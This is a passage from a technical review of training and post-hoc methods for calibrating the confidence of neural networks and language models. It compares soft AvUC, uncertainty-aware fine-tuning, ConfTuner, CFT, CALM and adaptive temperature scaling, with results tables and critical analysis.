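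That formula mistakenly rewards a model for becoming more confident in a confident error, because raising p shrinks the term. Karandikar and colleagues found that AvUC did not help ordinary networks, although it had worked for networks that learn a probability distribution over their weights. When they blocked the gradient through p, calibration improved. Their version, soft AvUC, leaves p out and replaces the threshold with a gradual transition.

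The table shows some of their results on two image tests, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. ECE is in percentage points and uses equal-count bins with squared gaps.

| Test | Training loss | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 78.7% | 9.10 | 5.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy + MMCE | 77.2% | 4.77 | 4.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal loss | 78.3% | 4.66 | 6.47 |
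| CIFAR-100 | Focal loss + soft-binned ECE | 78.6% | 2.30 | 5.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | Focal loss + soft AvUC | 78.1% | 1.57 | 4.15 |
| ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 75.8% | 3.81 | 2.17 |
| ImageNet | Cross-entropy + MMCE | 75.2% | 3.12 | 2.18 |
| ImageNet | Cross-entropy + soft-binned ECE | 74.7% | 3.11 | 1.92 |
| ImageNet | Cross-entropy + soft AvUC | 75.6% | 2.26 | 2.02 |

On CIFAR-100, the best combination had less than a third of the error of the temperature-scaled plain model. However, more than half of the improvement over cross-entropy came from focal loss, which left the model underconfident. The added penalty then raised its confidence. This was useful, but an overconfident language model needs its confidence lowered.

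On ImageNet, where all the models used cross-entropy, the best penalty on its own did slightly worse than temperature scaling. Combining the two gained at most a quarter of a percentage point. The penalties had a clearer advantage on altered or unfamiliar images, where a temperature fitted to the original data often fails. No single penalty was best on every test.

Temperature scaling made the best CIFAR-100 models less well calibrated because the usual method chooses the temperature with the lowest log loss, which may not have the lowest ECE. Karandikar and colleagues also tried choosing the temperature that minimises soft-binned ECE. This usually worked better, and it requires no retraining.

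### A version for free text

Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning*, adapted the idea to text. At each position in a training example, they compare the model's most probable next token with the reference token. If the two match, the position counts as right, and otherwise as wrong. Their uncertainty-aware loss is

−(1/n_W) · Σ_wrong Pᵢ · log( tanh Hᵢ ) − (1/n_R) · Σ_right (1 − Pᵢ) · log( 1 − tanh Hᵢ )

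where Pᵢ is the probability of the model's top token, Hᵢ is the entropy over the whole vocabulary, and n_W and n_R are the numbers of wrong and right positions in the batch.

The loss for a wrong token is 1.11 when its probability is 0.9 and the entropy is 0.3, but 0.04 when its probability is 0.4 and the entropy is 1.5. For a correct token, the losses in these two cases are 0.03 and 1.41. Unlike AvUC, this loss always decreases as the model becomes less confident in a wrong token.

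The loss is not a proper scoring rule, because it averages over right and wrong tokens separately. Suppose there are only two plausible tokens at every position and the model cannot tell easy positions from hard ones. The loss is then lowest when the top token has a probability of about 67%, whether that token is right 60% or 99% of the time. The loss rewards separating right tokens from wrong ones but does not tie confidence to accuracy, so any improvement in ECE has to be shown by experiment.

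Krishnan and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 and Gemma models for three passes over a fifth of each question set, then tested them on the rest. CoQA questions are about a passage that the model can read, while TriviaQA questions require it to answer from memory. Each cell below gives the figures for the original model, ordinary fine-tuning and the uncertainty-aware loss, in that order. The AUROC figures use semantic entropy to measure uncertainty.

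| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, CoQA | 83.5% / 92.5% / 92.6% | 0.056 / 0.034 / 0.009 | 0.747 / 0.689 / 0.774 |
| Llama 2 13B, CoQA | 85.5% / 94.1% / 94.6% | 0.056 / 0.032 / 0.008 | 0.711 / 0.691 / 0.769 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 70.5% / 65.3% / 71.1% | 0.230 / 0.241 / 0.209 | 0.832 / 0.837 / 0.842 |
| Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA | 76.1% / 69.7% / 77.1% | 0.213 / 0.224 / 0.137 | 0.837 / 0.841 / 0.845 |

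On CoQA, the new loss improved both calibration and ranking, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowered AUROC. On TriviaQA, the new loss raised AUROC by at most 0.005 over ordinary fine-tuning, and ECE stayed between 0.14 and 0.21, too high for a user to trust the model's confidence. Unlikelihood training, an older method that lowers the probability of unwanted tokens, came close to the new loss on the larger model, with an ECE of 0.152.

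The size of the accuracy gain on TriviaQA is uncertain because another table in the paper lists different figures for the 7B model: 63.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 67.5% with the new loss.

Krishnan and colleagues also tested the CoQA-trained 7B model on other material. On TriviaQA, AUROC from semantic entropy was 0.815 with the new loss and 0.787 with ordinary fine-tuning. The model also became better at recognising biomedical questions as unlike its training data, with AUROC rising from 0.790 to 0.906. When it wrote biographies, AUROC rose from 0.512 to 0.737 for the entropy of whole sampled replies, but only from 0.528 to 0.535 for semantic entropy. Krishnan and colleagues marked the biographies against GPT-4's versions, which may contain errors.

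The new loss made training only 6% to 7% slower. For questions about images, training combined it with ordinary cross-entropy and gave it more weight after the first fifth of the run. AUROC from semantic entropy rose from 0.537 to 0.664, but accuracy fell from 58.9% to 56.4%.

### When the model has memorised its training set

A penalty that compares confidence with correctness needs wrong answers to correct overconfidence, and a network that has made several passes over its training questions gets few of them wrong. Suppose a model answers every training question correctly with 98% confidence, but gets only 75% of new questions right at 95% confidence. Because it is 2 points underconfident on the training set, the penalty raises its confidence, which worsens its 20-point overconfidence on new questions.

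Karandikar and colleagues measured this problem on CIFAR-100. With cross-entropy, ordinary ECE was 0.45% on the training images and 6.88% on the test images, so a penalty computed on the training images had almost no calibration error to correct.

Their remedy, interleaved training, sets aside part of the training data. Each pass minimises cross-entropy on the larger part, then the calibration penalty on the part set aside. Because the model does not minimise cross-entropy on the held-out images, its accuracy on them is closer to its accuracy on new images.

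By the measure in the earlier table, interleaved training lowered the cross-entropy model's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 9.10 points to 6.10 with soft AvUC and 6.86 with soft-binned ECE. On CIFAR-10, an easier test, it raised ECE slightly, from 5.59 to 5.87 with soft AvUC and 5.84 with soft-binned ECE. Temperature scaling of the plain model gave a lower ECE than interleaved training on both datasets, reaching 5.36 on CIFAR-100 and 1.95 on CIFAR-10.

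Holding data back leaves fewer examples for training on the main loss, which matters most when labelled answers are scarce. The held-out examples also become less useful over repeated passes, because each update fits the model a little more closely to them. A developer could use the same labels to fit a temperature in a few seconds, so a held-out penalty has to improve on that to justify the extra training.

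The uncertainty-aware loss partly avoids the problem by averaging over wrong tokens separately. One wrong token among a thousand has as much weight as the other 999 combined, so the training signal from errors does not weaken as they become rare. Krishnan and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning lowered entropy on both right and wrong tokens, while their loss lowered it on right tokens and raised it on wrong ones. But they measured this on training batches, and a batch with no wrong tokens provides no training signal about errors.

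A more direct solution is to let the model answer each question as it normally would and train only the confidence it reports. This is easier with stated confidence, because the number comes after the answer and has its own tokens.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Researchers who train a model to state its confidence must choose a target figure for each question. According to *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) used the model's average accuracy on a group of similar questions. They grouped questions by category, while Ulmer and colleagues later clustered them automatically. If a model answers 60% of a category correctly, this method trains it to state 60% confidence on every question in that category, including those it always gets right or always gets wrong.

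Later methods set a confidence target for each question. According to Ulmer and colleagues, Mielke and others (2022) trained a classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer was right, then fine-tuned the model to express the corresponding level of confidence. SaySelf (2024) samples many answers to each question and bases the target on their consistency. In Li and colleagues' comparison, SaySelf's training data required 100 samples for each of 90,000 questions, or 9 million in total. Agreement among the samples is also no evidence of correctness if the model keeps making the same mistake.

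ConfTuner needs only one answer per question and a mark for whether it is right. The model writes its answer, followed by "Confidence:". Li and colleagues then read the probability πᵢ that it assigns to each level i from 0 to N, rescaled so that these probabilities add up to 1. The loss is

Σᵢ πᵢ · (y − i/N)²

This is the average Brier penalty over all the confidence levels the model might state. When the answer is wrong, stating 90% gives a squared error of 0.81 and stating 20% gives 0.04, so training shifts probability from stating 90% to stating 20%.

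If q is the true chance that the answer is right, the expected loss is

Σᵢ πᵢ · (i/N − q)² + q(1 − q)

As with ordinary squared error, only the first term depends on the model's confidence. That term is lowest when all the probability is on the level closest to q. If the model is right two times in three, it does best on a percentage scale by writing 67% every time.

Ordinary cross-entropy gives a different result if the training examples pair right answers with 100% and wrong answers with 0%. When two thirds of the answers are right, the best fit puts two thirds of the probability on "100" and one third on "0", so a user who sees only the most likely figure reads 100%. Reinforcement learning can use squared error as a reward, but it has to sample a figure each time, whereas this loss covers every possible figure at once.

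Li and colleagues trained three assistants on 2,000 HotpotQA questions about facts that usually take several steps to find. Training took two or three passes and about four minutes on four GPUs. The loss compares each confidence with a single outcome, so it doesn't need groups of answers, and batches of 16 to 24 were enough. Before training, the models got only 29% to 36% of the test questions right, so there were plenty of wrong answers to learn from. The other test sets covered trivia, grade-school mathematics, implicit reasoning and common misconceptions.

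| Model | ECE on HotpotQA | Average ECE, five sets | Average AUROC, five sets | Accuracy on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 | 36% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.616 → 0.686 | 29% → 29% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.522 → 0.681 | 32% → 30% |

ConfTuner also had lower average ECE and higher average AUROC than retrained versions of SaySelf and LACIE, which uses preference pairs. Accuracy usually fell slightly, but it fell more on the implicit-reasoning set, from 71% to 67% for Llama and from 68% to 62% for Ministral.

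Qwen remained badly overconfident, possibly because the slope of the loss for each confidence level is proportional to the probability the model already gives that level. A model that almost never states low confidence therefore gets only a weak push towards doing so. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### How far the training transfers

The Llama results on trivia suggest that ConfTuner does more than subtract a fixed amount from every stated confidence. After training, the model's accuracy was 72% on TriviaQA and 33% on HotpotQA, but its ECE was about 0.04 on both. A rescaling fitted to HotpotQA would have had to lower stated confidence from about 84% to about 36%. The same correction would probably have made the original model very underconfident on TriviaQA, where it was right 74% of the time.

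Transfer was weaker elsewhere. Llama's ECE on the implicit-reasoning set barely changed, from 0.147 to 0.139, and Qwen's ECE on grade-school mathematics stayed at 0.13. Ministral's AUROC on implicit reasoning was 0.51 before and after, no better than chance.

The choice of training questions also mattered. Li and colleagues trained another copy of Llama on grade-school mathematics instead of HotpotQA. Compared with the copy trained on HotpotQA, its ECE was lower on mathematics (0.075 versus 0.128) but much higher on HotpotQA (0.231 versus 0.041). On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.598, about the same as the original model's 0.602, so training on mathematics had not helped it distinguish its correct trivia answers from its incorrect ones.

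Changing how the models expressed confidence caused less trouble. Li and colleagues trained the models to give confidence as a number, then asked for "high", "medium" or "low". The trained Llama's average AUROC was 0.651, compared with 0.572 for the original model. They also asked the trained Llama to express uncertainty in its own words and had GPT-4o convert each phrase to a percentage. Average ECE was 0.148, compared with 0.191 for the original model under the same prompt.

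The trained Llama's confidence scores helped identify which answers to check. Li and colleagues sent the 100 to 400 answers with the lowest confidence to GPT-4o for revision. Accuracy on HotpotQA was up to 9.3% higher when they selected answers using the trained model's scores instead of the original model's. In another test, they trained Llama to judge answers that GPT-4o had written. Llama's average ECE was 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence.

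A simpler alternative came close to ConfTuner. Li and colleagues trained one linear layer to predict confidence from Llama's final internal activations, leaving Llama itself, and therefore its answers, unchanged. When they initialised the layer with Llama's own token embeddings, average ECE was 0.131 and AUROC was 0.656, compared with 0.108 and 0.674 for ConfTuner. The layer achieved more than four fifths of ConfTuner's reduction in ECE and more than three quarters of its gain in AUROC, so most of the information needed to predict confidence was already in the model.

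The trained Llama's stated confidence was also more reliable when it came after the answer. When the model had to state its confidence first, average ECE rose from 0.108 to 0.177 and AUROC fell from 0.674 to 0.643. This fits Finlay and colleagues' choice of different targets for confidence stated before and after the answer.

### Sampling from a distribution is a different skill

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) uses "calibration" in a different sense, to describe a model whose outputs follow a requested distribution. If a user asks many times for a random whole number from 1 to 10, such a model should give each number about 10% of the time. Ordinary assistants tend to repeat a few numbers.

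Baldelli and colleagues trained 12 models of 0.6 to 27 billion parameters to respond to requests for one random number from a named distribution, using two methods. The soft-target method calculates the correct probability of every possible next token and uses those probabilities as the training target. For a whole number drawn uniformly from 1 to 10, a model that writes one digit per token should start with "1" 20% of the time, since both 1 and 10 begin with it, and then stop or add "0" with equal probability. The hard-target method draws random numbers from the distribution and trains the model on them with ordinary cross-entropy.

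Training covered 24 families of distributions, and the main test used 12 others. Both versions reduced the distance between the models' samples and the target distribution, typically by a factor of two to four. With the same number of training steps, the two versions performed about equally well, although the hard-target version normally used about ten times as many steps. This agrees with the theory that cross-entropy on fresh samples teaches a model the right probabilities, even though each sample shows only one outcome.

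Some of the improvement transferred to ordinary language. Baldelli and colleagues asked the models for random cities, animals, foods and other items 100 times each. Qwen3 14B gave a different answer in 11% of its replies before soft-target training and 49% after. Variety rose in 9 of the 12 models, significantly in 8 of them, but fell in both Llama models and the smallest Qwen model. On a benchmark that rewards replies that are both varied and good, 8 models improved, but GPT-OSS 20B fell from 3.79 to 2.18.

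Both versions of the training also lowered a combined score on five short tests of knowledge and reasoning for 8 of the 12 models. The clearest loss was on grade-school mathematics. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on bare numbers, with no reasoning before them, may have made the models answer too briefly. The soft-target version also made 7 models less reliable at writing multiple-choice questions in the required format. However, some larger models improved on the combined score, including Qwen3 14B, which rose from 0.68 to 0.72.

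This training gives a model no feedback on whether its answers are right. The target comes from the request, and any number in the allowed range is acceptable. A model could simulate coin flips perfectly and still give a wrong date of birth with 95% confidence. Conversely, a well-calibrated model that knows the capital of Australia should say "Canberra" every time. Baldelli and colleagues draw the same distinction, and they do not test how the models' confidence in factual answers compares with the accuracy of those answers.

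## Retraining a preference-tuned model for calibration

Developers who download a preference-tuned model often cannot get its earlier checkpoints, and they cannot add a penalty to training that has already finished. They can still train the model further or rescale its probabilities. Xiao and colleagues compared these two options on the same models and questions, so their experiment is the most direct test of whether a calibration penalty improves on preference tuning alone.

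They used four released models whose overconfidence they attribute to preference collapse: the Tülu version of Llama 3.1 8B, Vicuna 7B, Olmo 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The training set had 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA (elementary science). One test used 2,000 other questions from the same sources, and the other used 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions. Each model made five passes over the training questions, with added LoRA weights and a low learning rate of 0.000005.

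### The two regimes

Xiao and colleagues expected the result to depend on how accurate a model already is. Their theory defines a\* as the highest accuracy a model can have with no calibration error. A model below a\* is in the "calibratable" regime, where it can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. A model above a\* is in the "non-calibratable" regime, where some calibration error must remain.

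They also prove that for any accuracy a, some model has a class-wise calibration error of at most

2 · |a\* − a|

For example, if a\* is 60%, some model with 50% accuracy has an error of at most 0.20. A badly trained model can exceed that bound, but Xiao and colleagues expect fine-tuning to bring the error below it easily.

The two regimes follow from the definition of a\*, so no one can use them to make predictions without knowing its value, which Xiao and colleagues leave as an open problem. That value must also depend on the particular network's limits. A model that answered every question correctly with 100% confidence would be perfectly accurate and perfectly calibrated. For a network that could learn to do this, a\* would be 100% and the non-calibratable regime would be empty.

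The theory motivates two training methods. Calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) is meant for the calibratable regime and computes the cross-entropy loss only on the answer letter. Regularised CFT (RCFT) also computes the loss on the words of the question. This raises accuracy so much that Xiao and colleagues assume the model has passed a\*, so they add a calibration penalty.

### How the penalty sets its target

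The full loss is

cross-entropy + λ · ‖ t(x) − c(x) ‖²

where c(x) is the list of probabilities the model gives the four options on question x, and t(x) is a list of target probabilities. On each pass over the data, the algorithm updates the targets in three steps:

1. Sort the training questions into equal-width bins by the probability of the model's preferred option.
2. Find the share of questions in each bin that the model answers correctly.
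3. Make that share the target for the preferred option, and divide the remaining probability among the other three options, keeping the order in which the model ranked them.

Suppose a model assigns four options probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%, and it is right on 60% of the questions in that bin. The target for the first option is then 60%. A formula based on the tanh function divides the remaining 40% more evenly among the other three, giving them about 15%, 14% and 11%.

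The target is the same whether the 90% answer is right or wrong. Like MMCE, the penalty corrects the general level of confidence but relies on cross-entropy to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Xiao and colleagues describe the procedure as an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a standard method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and fitting a model to them. Their convergence guarantee holds only for two answer options, a cross-entropy penalty and direct control over the option probabilities. The experiments used four options, squared error and a neural network, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

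The bin accuracies come from the training questions, so if the model has memorised its training set, the targets are too high for new questions. Karandikar and colleagues measured this problem.

### Calibration, accuracy and win rates

The next table shows ECE with ten bins. Each cell gives the result on questions from the training sources, then the result on ARC-Challenge.

| Model | Tuned model | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | CFT | RCFT |
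|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.190 / 0.101 | 0.024 / 0.069 | 0.090 / 0.081 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.122 / 0.082 | 0.038 / 0.033 | 0.047 / 0.067 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.101 / 0.050 | 0.054 / 0.023 | 0.099 / 0.078 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.187 / 0.112 | 0.065 / 0.042 | 0.098 / 0.073 |

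Accuracy on the same two tests was as follows. Temperature scaling leaves it unchanged.

| Model | Tuned model | Label smoothing | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.3% / 78.1% | 63.7% / 71.2% | 64.1% / 80.0% | 83.4% / 79.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 43.4% / 52.3% | 45.2% / 57.7% | 44.8% / 61.7% | 60.2% / 60.4% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 62.1% / 66.4% | 68.1% / 64.3% | 66.1% / 70.9% | 85.1% / 71.0% |
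| Mistral 7B | 63.3% / 75.7% | 64.8% / 70.0% | 65.1% / 78.6% | 83.0% / 77.7% |

CFT had the lowest ECE on the training sources for all four models and raised accuracy slightly. On ARC-Challenge, CFT clearly beat temperature scaling for Olmo and Mistral, matched it for Llama, and did worse for Vicuna. By chance, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.02 on a test of this size if its answers were spread evenly over the bins. Llama's 0.024 is therefore about as low as the test can measure, and gaps of 0.01 between methods mean little.

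Label smoothing left most of the overconfidence in place in three of the four models. This is puzzling because CFT fine-tunes the model towards a target of 100% on the right letter, and label smoothing lowers that target, so it should leave the model less confident than CFT does. A difference in training settings may explain the result, in which case label smoothing can reduce overconfidence more than the table shows.

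Neither recipe seems to undo the benefits of preference tuning. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, GPT-4 compared the retrained models' replies with the original models' replies. It chose the CFT model's reply 46% to 62% of the time and the RCFT model's 46% to 50%. Win rates against GPT-4o's replies changed by less than two points after retraining. Changes were no larger on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

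Xiao and colleagues also measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the preferred reply in a preference pair, and that share changed by less than two points too. These tests show that the models kept their general quality, but not whether confidence in free-text answers improved.

### What the penalty contributes

The CFT results in the table come from training without the penalty (λ = 0), because Xiao and colleagues found that adding it made little difference. The recipe with the best calibration is therefore ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 labelled questions. Xie, Liu and Yao also found that SFT on test-like questions repaired calibration without a penalty.

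RCFT uses the penalty, and Xiao and colleagues varied its weight. Each cell in the table below gives ECE, then accuracy, on questions from the same sources as the training data.

| Penalty weight | Llama 3.1 8B | Vicuna 7B | Olmo 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.088 / 89.6% | 0.122 / 83.2% | 0.100 / 88.5% | 0.098 / 90.9% |
| λ = 0.4 | 0.154 / 84.1% | 0.162 / 73.2% | 0.177 / 84.3% | 0.132 / 80.9% |
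| λ = 1 | 0.090 / 83.4% | 0.047 / 60.2% | 0.099 / 85.1% | 0.098 / 83.0% |
| λ = 1.8 | 0.018 / 43.7% | 0.105 / 38.8% | 0.004 / 49.0% | 0.037 / 42.2% |
| Penalty only | 0.000 / 24.8% | 0.013 / 22.9% | 0.003 / 27.7% | 0.002 / 26.7% |

At λ = 1, the setting Xiao and colleagues chose, three models had almost identical ECE to that with no penalty, but their accuracy was 3 to 8 points lower. Llama's error rate was 16.6% instead of 10.4%. Only Vicuna became clearly better calibrated, and it lost 23 points of accuracy. At λ = 0.4, all four models had worse ECE and accuracy than with no penalty. At λ = 1.8, ECE fell sharply for three models, but all four were less accurate than before any retraining.

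ECE can stay the same while a model's confidence changes. A model that is 89.6% accurate and always 100% confident has an ECE of 0.104, so Llama's 0.088 at λ = 0 is close to the maximum for an overconfident model with that accuracy. If all its calibration error was overconfidence, the penalty lowered its average confidence from 98.5% at λ = 0 to 92.4% at λ = 1, but accuracy also fell by about six points, so the gap between them stayed the same.

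The fall in accuracy probably happens because the penalty's target for each bin depends on the bin's accuracy. The penalty never favours the right option over the others, so it doesn't restore a ranking that training has disturbed. Each disturbance lowers a bin's accuracy and therefore its target. The lower target brings the probabilities of the four options closer together, which makes their ranking easier to disturb again. The process can settle once each option has a probability of about 25%, and training on the penalty alone ended there.

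The penalty would have had a fairer test if Xiao and colleagues had applied temperature scaling to the retrained model with λ = 0, as they did to the original tuned models. Temperature scaling would not have changed that model's accuracy, which was 83% to 91%. If it had also brought ECE below 0.09, the penalty would have had no advantage, and calling these models non-calibratable would be hard to defend. The results also lack a Brier score and AUROC, so they don't show whether any training recipe made wrong answers easier to identify.

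### A large jump in accuracy

Computing the loss on the question text raised accuracy from 62% to 90% for Llama and from 43% to 83% for Vicuna, before any penalty was added. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain to the model learning the subject matter from the whole question, which helps it answer new questions. They argue that a loss on the answer letter teaches the model how to respond, which affects its confidence but not what it knows.

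The ARC-Challenge results do not fit that explanation well. If the models had learned science and medicine more deeply, RCFT should have helped there too, but it scored about the same as CFT for every model. Training on 3,000 questions also seems unlikely to teach the facts needed to answer 2,000 different ones, many of them from medical entrance exams. Overlap between the training and test questions would produce this pattern, although the paper contains no direct evidence of any. Until someone repeats the result with carefully separated questions, RCFT's accuracy is a weak argument for the recipe.

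### Ten bins or fourteen

A reviewer asked whether the results depended on the number of bins, so Xiao and colleagues repeated the scoring with 14 bins. The table compares temperature scaling (TS) with calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) under both bin counts.

| Model and test | TS, 10 bins | CFT, 10 bins | TS, 14 bins | CFT, 14 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, training sources | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.116 | 0.044 |
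| Vicuna, training sources | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| Olmo, training sources | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.049 | 0.059 |
| Mistral, training sources | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.077 | 0.060 |
| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.056 | 0.052 |
| Vicuna, ARC-Challenge | 0.022 | 0.033 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| Olmo, ARC-Challenge | 0.116 | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.057 |
| Mistral, ARC-Challenge | 0.099 | 0.042 | 0.109 | 0.051 |

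CFT wins six of the eight comparisons with ten bins and five with fourteen. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the overall picture holds, but the winner changes in three comparisons. The largest change is for Olmo on ARC-Challenge, where CFT's error is a fifth of temperature scaling's with ten bins but twice temperature scaling's with fourteen. They cite that model and test as their example of temperature scaling failing on unfamiliar questions.

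Changing the bins is very unlikely to explain the whole drop from 0.116 to 0.027. It could do so only if overconfident and underconfident answers alternated along the confidence scale in a very particular pattern. The new bins may also have changed the temperatures, which Xiao and colleagues chose by minimising ECE on a validation set, but different temperatures can't explain why the class-wise error of the untreated Olmo model also fell, from 0.133 to 0.063. Some other part of the evaluation probably changed as well.

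On the class-wise scores, which test the probability of every option, temperature scaling beat CFT in five of eight comparisons with ten bins and six of eight with fourteen. CFT's advantage is therefore limited to the confidence of the chosen answer, and it is small for two of the four models.

### Temperature scaling as a cheaper rival

Temperature scaling replaces the logit zᵢ of each option with zᵢ/T, where T is the same for every question:

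pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ_k exp(z_k/T)

If the logits for four options are 4, 1, 0 and 0, the first option has a probability of 92% at a temperature of 1 and 67% at a temperature of 2. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the options. If each question has two options, it also doesn't change how the questions rank by confidence, so AUROC stays the same, but with four options AUROC can shift slightly.

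The usual way to choose T is to minimise log loss on a set of labelled questions. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives

average of z_y = average of Σ_k p_k z_k

where z_y is the logit of the right option. In words, the right options must have the same average logit as the model's own probabilities imply. In an overconfident model, the right side is too large, and raising T brings it down. One equation fixes one number, so temperature scaling can correct a general excess of confidence but not a model that is overconfident about medicine and underconfident about history.

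CFT's main attraction is that it needs little compute. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that retraining takes under a minute on one GPU for a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model. Anyone with the 3,000 labelled questions that CFT requires could also fit a temperature, so CFT is worth using only if it works better than temperature scaling.

### Retesting the same models

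Jin and colleagues, who include several of CFT's developers, used the same four models and a similar mix of questions, with ARC-Challenge added. In one setting, they trained the models with each method on questions like those in the test. In the other, they trained them on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The table shows ECE in the two settings, in that order. CALM is their new method.

| Model | Untreated | Temperature scaling | CFT | CALM |
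|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.178 | 0.022 / 0.251 | 0.241 / 0.171 | 0.175 / 0.105 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.029 / 0.095 | 0.239 / 0.175 | 0.038 / 0.038 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 / 0.061 | 0.237 / 0.181 | 0.086 / 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.056 / 0.274 | 0.245 / 0.204 | 0.253 / 0.082 |

With similar questions, CFT did not repeat its earlier success. Its ECE was about 0.24 for every model, which was worse than no treatment for three of them. Temperature scaling gave ECEs of 0.02 to 0.06, close to what Xiao and colleagues had reported for CFT. In the original experiment, Llama's ECE after temperature scaling was 0.113, so that experiment may have used a poorly fitted temperature.

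The retest changed the CFT recipe by using a learning rate 20 times higher and adding a calibration term to the loss. That term had a fixed scale of 0.001, so at the chosen setting each unit of it counted a thousandth as much as a unit of cross-entropy. Unless the calibration term's raw values were very large, the retest mainly measured the effect of more aggressive fine-tuning.

Accuracy rose by 5 to 12 points, compared with 1 to 4 in the original experiment. ECE also rose for every model except Mistral, so the other three models' confidence probably grew even faster than their accuracy. Xie, Tang and colleagues had seen ECE reach its lowest point early in fine-tuning and then climb. CFT seems to work when training is light enough to end near that point, which a developer has to find for each model.

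Temperature scaling has the opposite weakness. A temperature fitted on Alpaca left Llama and Vicuna worse calibrated than no treatment and helped Mistral only a little. For Llama, the best temperature was 2.18 on the multiple-choice questions but 0.53 on Alpaca, so the Alpaca value raised confidence that was already too high. This is a severe test because Alpaca contains instructions of every kind. In the original experiment, a temperature fitted on three sets of exam-style questions lowered ECE on ARC-Challenge for all four models.

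CALM builds the correction into the model, which is meant to make the correction transfer better. It adjusts each vocabulary token's logit with a multiplier and offset specific to that token. Training alternates between two levels. The lower level fits the model to its training answers with cross-entropy, and the upper level changes the model and the adjustments together to raise the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out questions. A weight that the algorithm recomputes at each step keeps the entropy from growing at the expense of the fit to the training answers. The upper level needs no labels but, like the entropy penalty, it doesn't measure how often the model is right.

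After training on Alpaca, CALM had the lowest ECE for three of the four models, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. The advantage is uncertain for Llama and Mistral because their ECE varied widely over three runs, averaging 0.110 for Llama (standard deviation 0.085) and 0.149 for Mistral (standard deviation 0.121). The ECE figures that Jin and colleagues list for choosing CALM's learning rates also match the reported test results, so the choice of learning rates may have made CALM look better than it is. When similar questions were available for calibration, temperature scaling beat CALM on every model and took under a minute, compared with about two hours for CALM.

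Jin and colleagues also tested free-text answers by training on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and testing on TriviaQA. They measured confidence as the share of 20 samples that agreed in meaning. The average calibration error was 0.085 for the untreated models, 0.067 for CALM and 0.111 for CFT. CFT had the highest error even after they tuned the weight of its calibration term for each model. The test used only 300 questions, so the gap between CALM and the untreated models could be noise. The results show no sign that CFT's benefit on exam questions carries over to open-ended ones.

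### Temperatures for each token

A single temperature applies the same scaling throughout a reply, although only a few tokens carry the facts. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces ATS, a method that varies the temperature from token to token. ATS leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds one small transformer layer that takes the model's final internal activations as input. For each position in the text, the layer outputs a number τ, and ATS multiplies all the logits at that position by e^τ. This changes how far the top-ranked token is ahead of the others, but not which token ranks first.

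ATS learns from a general instruction set, so it needs no labelled test questions. Its loss depends on whether the model's top token matches the reference token:

- if it matches, −(1 − α) · log p_y
- if it does not, −(α/V) · Σ_k log p_k

p_y is the probability of the reference token, V is the vocabulary size and α sets the balance between the two cases. A match gives the usual cross-entropy loss, while a mismatch pulls the probabilities towards a uniform distribution, so ATS never learns to be more confident in a wrong token. The table shows ECE for the chat model uncorrected, with a single temperature and with ATS. Both corrections used the same instruction data.

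| Model | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.298 / 0.270 / 0.125 | 0.221 / 0.187 / 0.069 | 0.507 / 0.492 / 0.197 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.228 / 0.175 / 0.092 | 0.150 / 0.065 / 0.061 | 0.484 / 0.443 / 0.192 |
| Qwen 7B Chat | 0.141 / 0.093 / 0.050 | 0.272 / 0.269 / 0.254 | 0.372 / 0.313 / 0.165 |

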